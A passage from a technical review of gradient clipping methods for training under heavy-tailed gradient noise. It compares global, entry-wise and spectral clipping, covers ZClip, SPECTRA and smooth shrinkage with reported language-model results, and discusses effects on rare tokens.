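Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues showed that SGD can fail when the gradient noise has infinite variance, because a single step at any learning rate fixed in advance then gives the weights infinite variance. Clipping avoids this by reducing the effective learning rate when the sampled gradient is large.

The price is that the clipped gradient is no longer right on average. Take one weight whose noisy gradient g satisfies E|g|^p ≤ σ^p for some moment order p between 1 and 2. Clipping changes g only when |g| exceeds τ, and |g| is then at most |g|^p/τ^(p−1), which limits the bias. The clipped gradient is never larger than τ, so its square is at most |g|^p·τ^(2−p), which limits the variance:

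```
bias      ≤  σ^p / τ^(p−1)
variance  ≤  σ^p · τ^(2−p)
```

With p = 1.5 and σ = 1, a threshold of τ = 100 allows a bias of up to 0.1 and a variance of up to 10. Raising τ to 10,000 lowers the bias bound to 0.01 but raises the variance bound to 100. With p = 2, the variance bound does not depend on τ. Yukhimchuk and colleagues point out that their bound is then best without clipping.

The best threshold depends on the number of steps K. Leaving constants aside and setting σ = 1, the average squared gradient over a run is at most

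```
1/(η·K)  +  η·τ^(2−p)  +  τ^(−2(p−1))
```

The first term is the progress still to be made, the second comes from the variance, and the third is the squared bias. A learning rate of η = τ^(−p) makes the last two equal, and a threshold of τ = K^(1/(3p−2)) makes all three equal. The size of the gradient then falls as K^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)), which matches the lower bound of Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues.

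| Moment order p | Threshold for 100,000 steps, in units of σ | Extra steps needed to halve the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 16 times as many |
| 1.5 | 100 | 32 times as many |
| 1.2 | 1,300 | 256 times as many |

The clipping threshold should be higher when tails are heavier, because rare, large values contribute more of the average gradient. At p = 1.5, at most one gradient in 1,000 can exceed 100σ, so clipping that follows this theory would rarely change a gradient.

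### When clipping cannot help

Marshall, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *To Clip or not to Clip*, worked out the trade-off more exactly for linear regression with Gaussian inputs in many dimensions. Training uses one new example per step. They describe clipping by two factors. The first, μ, is the share of the expected descent that survives clipping, and for Gaussian inputs it equals the probability that clipping leaves a gradient alone. The second, ν, is the share of the mean squared gradient that survives. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the loss R above its minimum changes at the rate

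```
−2·η·μ·R  +  η²·ν·(R + s²/2)
```

where s² is the variance of the random errors in the targets. Dividing the learning rate by μ restores the original descent and multiplies the noise term by ν/μ². Clipping therefore speeds up training only if ν is smaller than μ².

This never happens when the errors are Gaussian. Clipping at one standard deviation gives μ = 0.68 and ν = 0.52, or 11% more noise for the same descent, and lower thresholds are worse. But if 1% of the prediction errors come from a distribution 100 times wider than the rest, clipping at three standard deviations of the ordinary errors keeps 99% of the descent and reduces the noise about 90-fold.

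Marshall and colleagues found that stability follows a different rule, and that clipping raises the largest stable learning rate whenever μ is greater than ν. In the Gaussian example, clipping raises this limit by 32% without speeding up training, so a higher stable learning rate is not a sign of heavy tails.

Clipping can also make SGD less stable. Suppose 40% of the targets are wrong by exactly +λ or −λ and the rest are correct. Close to the optimum, clipping at 0.9λ removes the useful part of the gradient from the examples with wrong targets but reduces the gradient's mean square by only 19%, so the largest stable learning rate falls by about a quarter.

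### Three ways to clip a matrix

For a gradient matrix G with singular values σₖ and singular vectors uₖ and vₖ, the three common kinds of clipping are

```
global:      G · min(1, τ/‖G‖)
entry-wise:  G_ij → sign(G_ij) · min(|G_ij|, τ)
spectral:    Σ_k min(σ_k, τ) · u_k v_kᵀ
```

Here ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G. Global clipping usually takes this sum over every matrix in the model.

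The three methods respond to different things. Suppose we change a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in one of two ways. The first sets a single entry to 100. The second adds +0.1 or −0.1 to every entry, in a pattern whose only non-zero singular value is also 100.

| Matrix | Whole-matrix norm | Largest entry | Top singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1,000 | about 5 | 63 |
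| With one entry of 100 | 1,005 | 100 | 110 |
| With the spread-out pattern | 1,005 | about 5 | 110 |

Global clipping at 1,000 barely reduces either change, since it multiplies every entry by 0.995 and leaves a top singular value of 109. Entry-wise clipping at 5 cuts the single outlier to 5 and barely changes the other entries. This returns the top singular value to about 63, but entry-wise clipping does not reduce the pattern. Spectral clipping at 63 limits both changes, but it leaves the outlying entry at about 58 because it only lowers the outlier's singular value to that of the strongest direction in ordinary noise.

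Real gradient noise has some of both, judging by the localization ratio and the size of its largest entries, so clipping a single entry would change little.

When every weight has its own independent outliers, entry-wise clipping works better in theory. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues compared error bounds for the two methods on strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction. If all d weights have equally heavy noise, a direct calculation gives a bound for global clipping that is d^(2/p−1) times higher than the one for entry-wise clipping. For a million weights and p = 1.5, that is a factor of 100. The published comparison has a larger factor, which seems looser than necessary. Global clipping does worse because an outlier in any one weight shrinks the gradient of all the others.

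Jiang and colleagues make a similar case for spectral clipping. Suppose the noise is one random direction 100 times as strong as the true gradient's strongest direction. Global clipping to the strength of the gradient's strongest direction keeps about 1% of the signal. Spectral clipping at the same threshold provably keeps at least a third of the signal, and usually keeps nearly all of it.

Their analysis assumes such a spike at every step. If it occurs at one step in 1,000, global clipping loses most of the signal at that step and none at the other 999, so its disadvantage is much smaller.

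### A cap that follows the gradient norm

A fixed cap on the norm has another weakness, which is that typical norms change during training. If the average norm falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a cap of 1.0 no longer affects a gradient of norm 0.9, although that is now 4.5 times the average. Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, therefore let the cap follow recent norms. Their method keeps running averages of the norm's mean and standard deviation over roughly the last 33 steps, and applies the rule

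```
z        = (norm − mean) / (standard deviation)
new norm = mean + (2.5²/z) · (standard deviation)      if z > 2.5
```

If the running mean of the gradient norm is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.02, a gradient of norm 0.9 has a z-score of 35, and ZClip shrinks its norm to 0.204. The more extreme the gradient, the closer its new norm is to the mean. ZClip then updates the running averages with the new norm, so one spike does not raise the threshold for the next.

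Kumar and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens with AdamW. At a learning rate of 0.001, the loss spiked 12 times without clipping and 6 times with a fixed cap of 1.0. It did not spike with ZClip, or with AutoClip, an older method that sets the cap at a percentile of all past gradient norms. When ZClip's threshold was raised from 2.5 to 3.5 or 4 standard deviations, the loss spiked once.

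The training losses show how the benefit depends on the learning rate.

| Peak learning rate | Fixed cap of 1.0 | ZClip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| 0.001 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| 0.003 | 5.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.005 | 7.28 | 5.91 |

At a learning rate of 0.0005, where the fixed cap did best, ZClip lowered the loss by only 0.03. Most of ZClip's advantage came from staying stable at 0.003, where the fixed cap failed. At that higher rate, ZClip reached the fixed cap's best result with 18.6 billion fewer tokens. Training diverged with both methods at 0.005.

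These spike counts are the most direct evidence that limiting large gradients can prevent loss spikes, but they do not show that noise starts the spikes. A growing instability also produces large gradients, and a cap that reacts within one step can stop it early. The runs used β2 = 0.999, which made spikes more frequent in other experiments. A fixed cap well below 1.0 might also have done better, since the typical gradient norm fell during training.

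ZClip does not assume heavy tails either. It treats recent gradient norms as roughly Gaussian, which Kumar and colleagues found to be a reasonable approximation in the middle of training but not near the start. The norm combines the squares of a billion entries, so it can look Gaussian even when some entries are outliers.

### Clipping singular values

Jiang and colleagues apply spectral clipping mainly to the update, after the optimizer has computed it from the gradients. Their method, SPECTRA, works with any optimizer that uses weight decay. Finding exact singular values takes a lot of computation, so SPECTRA uses repeated matrix multiplications to replace each singular value s with s/√(1 + s²/c²), which is close to s when s is much smaller than c and never exceeds c.

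The models had 780 million parameters and were trained on educational web text for 16,000 steps of about a million tokens each. Signum is sign descent with momentum, and AdEMAMix and MARS are more recent optimizers related to Adam.

| Optimizer | Validation loss | With 20% more steps | With SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.608 | 2.590 | 2.582 |
| Signum | 2.600 | 2.580 | 2.573 |
| AdEMAMix | 2.591 | 2.571 | 2.574 |
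| MARS | 2.598 | 2.579 | 2.573 |

SPECTRA made each step about 2% slower, but for most of these optimizers it helped more than training for 20% longer. It also kept training stable in a 124-million-parameter model that used Signum with a high learning rate and small batches of 16,000 tokens. Signum alone was unstable in that setting.

These gains probably don't come from removing extreme noise. The recommended threshold c is about 10, but the top singular value of a sign update is at least 28 for a 768 by 768 matrix. With Signum, SPECTRA therefore reshapes every update, much as Muon does, even when the gradient isn't extreme. In the small-batch experiment, Jiang and colleagues also tried clipping the singular values of the gradient before it entered the momentum. Clipping at that point should help most if noise spikes are the problem, but it hardly changed the loss curve.

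Limiting the updates also limits the weights. With a weight decay of 0.1 and c = 10, no square weight matrix can have a top singular value above about 100 in the long run. Jiang and colleagues prove that SPECTRA amounts to minimizing the loss under such a limit, with an additional penalty on large weights. This effect on the weights may be enough to explain any benefit from SPECTRA.

The AdamW results better support an explanation based on a few extreme directions. In a 160-million-parameter model, SPECTRA lowered the loss from 2.958 to 2.936 with a threshold of c = 10 and to 2.940 with c = 50. If the entries of Adam's update were unrelated and of typical size, the top singular value of a 768 by 768 update would be about 13. A threshold of 50 therefore mainly affects updates with an unusually strong direction, but such a direction can come from the true gradient as well as from noise.

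Yukhimchuk and colleagues clip the gradient before it enters the momentum. They use a separate threshold for each layer, such as the 85th percentile of the last 100 values of that layer's largest singular value. To save time, they estimate only the ten largest singular values, then subtract the part of each that exceeds the threshold.

A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a lower training loss on web text with this method than with global clipping, whether the optimizer was momentum SGD, Adam or Muon. For momentum SGD, the loss was 2.6% lower after 45 minutes. The percentile rule clips about 15% of steps even when nothing unusual happens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of extreme gradients.

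A second experiment added artificial noise to a small network at 10% of steps. The noise had a tail index of 1.1 and a single non-zero singular value, so it lay in a single direction, which suits spectral clipping best. Momentum SGD with spectral clipping did better than both Adam and momentum SGD with global clipping.

Yukhimchuk and colleagues prove the same rate for spectral clipping as for global clipping. Their variance bound for spectral clipping has an additional factor of k^(1−p/2), where k is the smaller dimension of the matrix. For k = 768 and p = 1.5, this factor is about 5.

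### Shrinking the largest entries

Song and colleagues asked whether entry-wise clipping could control the top singular value with less computation. They model the noise in each entry as Gaussian most of the time, with occasional draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. Under this model, an enormous entry is almost certainly noise and carries almost no information about the true gradient, so the best estimate of the true gradient is close to zero, whereas ordinary clipping would reduce the entry only to τ.

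The exact estimate has no simple formula. As a substitute they use smooth shrinkage, which replaces each entry x by

```
x · e^(−|x|/τ)
```

An entry of 0.1τ becomes 0.09τ, an entry of τ becomes 0.37τ, and an entry of 10τ becomes 0.0005τ. The exponential form comes from assuming that evidence of contamination builds up at a constant rate as an entry grows. This assumption is convenient, but it was not derived from measured gradients.

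They tested smooth shrinkage on their 276-million-parameter model. With AdamW, they applied it to the update and set τ at each step to the 99.5th percentile of the entries' absolute values. With Muon, they applied it to the momentum before Muon equalized the singular values. They tuned the learning rate and the percentile for each method, and measured how soon each run reached the final loss of the optimizer without clipping.

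| Optimizer | Speed-up with hard entry-wise clipping | Speed-up with smooth shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.057 | 1.076 |
| Muon | 1.004 | 1.019 |

Song and colleagues report that smooth shrinkage gives token savings of 7.6% with AdamW and 1.9% with Muon, but the first figure is a speed-up of 1.076, which means 7.1% fewer tokens. Hard clipping already provides three quarters of the gain with AdamW. The small gain with Muon is plausible because Muon already keeps any one direction from dominating the update.

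Clipping after Adam cannot remove very extreme values, because Adam has already compressed them. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99, once the early bias corrections have faded, no entry of the update can exceed about 2.3, roughly ten times its typical size. Clipping at this stage is also too late to stop an outlier from inflating the second-moment estimate v, whereas SPAM clips before v is updated.

The two spectral studies conflict on how SPECTRA compares with Muon. Jiang and colleagues found that AdamW with SPECTRA beat a version of Muon, with a loss of 2.582 against 2.595. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the same combination never reached Muon's final loss. The studies used different models, data and batch sizes, so it is uncertain which method is better.

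### Why symmetric noise is easier

Song and colleagues also prove that their convergence rate does not worsen as the tails get heavier. The size of the gradient falls as K^(−1/4), even when the noise includes draws from a Cauchy distribution, whose tail index is 1 and whose mean does not exist. They assume that the noise is symmetric, so their result is consistent with the limit proved by Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues.

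If the true gradient is zero and the noise is symmetric, clipping removes equal amounts from the positive and negative sides, so the average stays at zero. If the true gradient is small, clipping only makes the average somewhat smaller. For example, with a true gradient of 0.1, Cauchy noise of scale 1 and a threshold of 5, the clipped gradient averages about 0.087. The bias is always a fraction of the true gradient, so it goes to zero as the gradient does. The threshold can therefore stay constant, and heavier tails affect only the constants in the bound.

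With asymmetric noise, clipping can reverse the direction of descent. In the earlier example, where nine batches in ten give −1 and the tenth gives +19, clipping at 5 changes the average from +1 to −0.4. The average keeps the right sign only if the threshold exceeds 9.

### Fewer spikes or a lower loss?

| Method | What it limits | Effect on loss | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZClip | Norm of the whole gradient | 2.24 instead of 2.27 at the best rate for a fixed cap | No spikes instead of 6, at a higher rate |
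| SPECTRA | Singular values of the update | 2.582 instead of 2.608 with AdamW | Stable at a high rate with Signum |
| Spectral clipping | Singular values of the gradient | 2.6% lower with momentum SGD | – |
| Smooth shrinkage | Entries of the update | Same loss with 7% fewer tokens with AdamW | – |

Only the ZClip study counts spikes. A lower final loss is weak evidence of fewer spikes, because clipping also changes the size and shape of ordinary updates. For instance, smooth shrinkage with its threshold at the 99.5th percentile multiplies a typical Gaussian entry by about 0.79. Comparing spike counts at the same learning rate, with each method clipping the same share of steps, would be more informative.

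### What clipping discards

The noise from rare tokens is very asymmetric. For a token that appears once in every thousand batches, many gradients of +0.001 lower its probability, and an occasional gradient of −0.999 raises it.

Entry-wise clipping at 0.1 reduces the rare large gradient to −0.1 and leaves the small ones unchanged. Under SGD, the token's probability then falls to a tenth of its true value, where the small gradients and the clipped one balance again. The loss is then 2.3 higher each time the token appears. If such tokens made up 1% of the text, the average loss would rise by about 0.014, more than half of the reduction in loss that AdamW got from SPECTRA.

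The other kinds of clipping distort the gradients of rare tokens less selectively. Global clipping scales the whole batch's gradient by a single factor, so a rare token loses influence only when its batch has a large gradient. Spectral clipping reduces the influence of a badly predicted token when that token creates a dominant direction in the gradient. Such tokens include errors in the text and names and facts that the model has yet to learn.

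Song and colleagues suspect that smooth shrinkage beats hard clipping because rare tokens often produce extreme gradient entries. They did not test this, and they model such entries as contamination. Masking the 0.2% of tokens with extreme losses removed major loss spikes but made the model learn less well, which is some reason for caution about discarding extreme values.

An average validation loss can hide worse predictions of rare tokens, because those tokens contribute little to it. Sorting the validation tokens by frequency, as Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues did when they compared Adam with SGD, would show whether a clipped run predicts common tokens better but rare ones worse.
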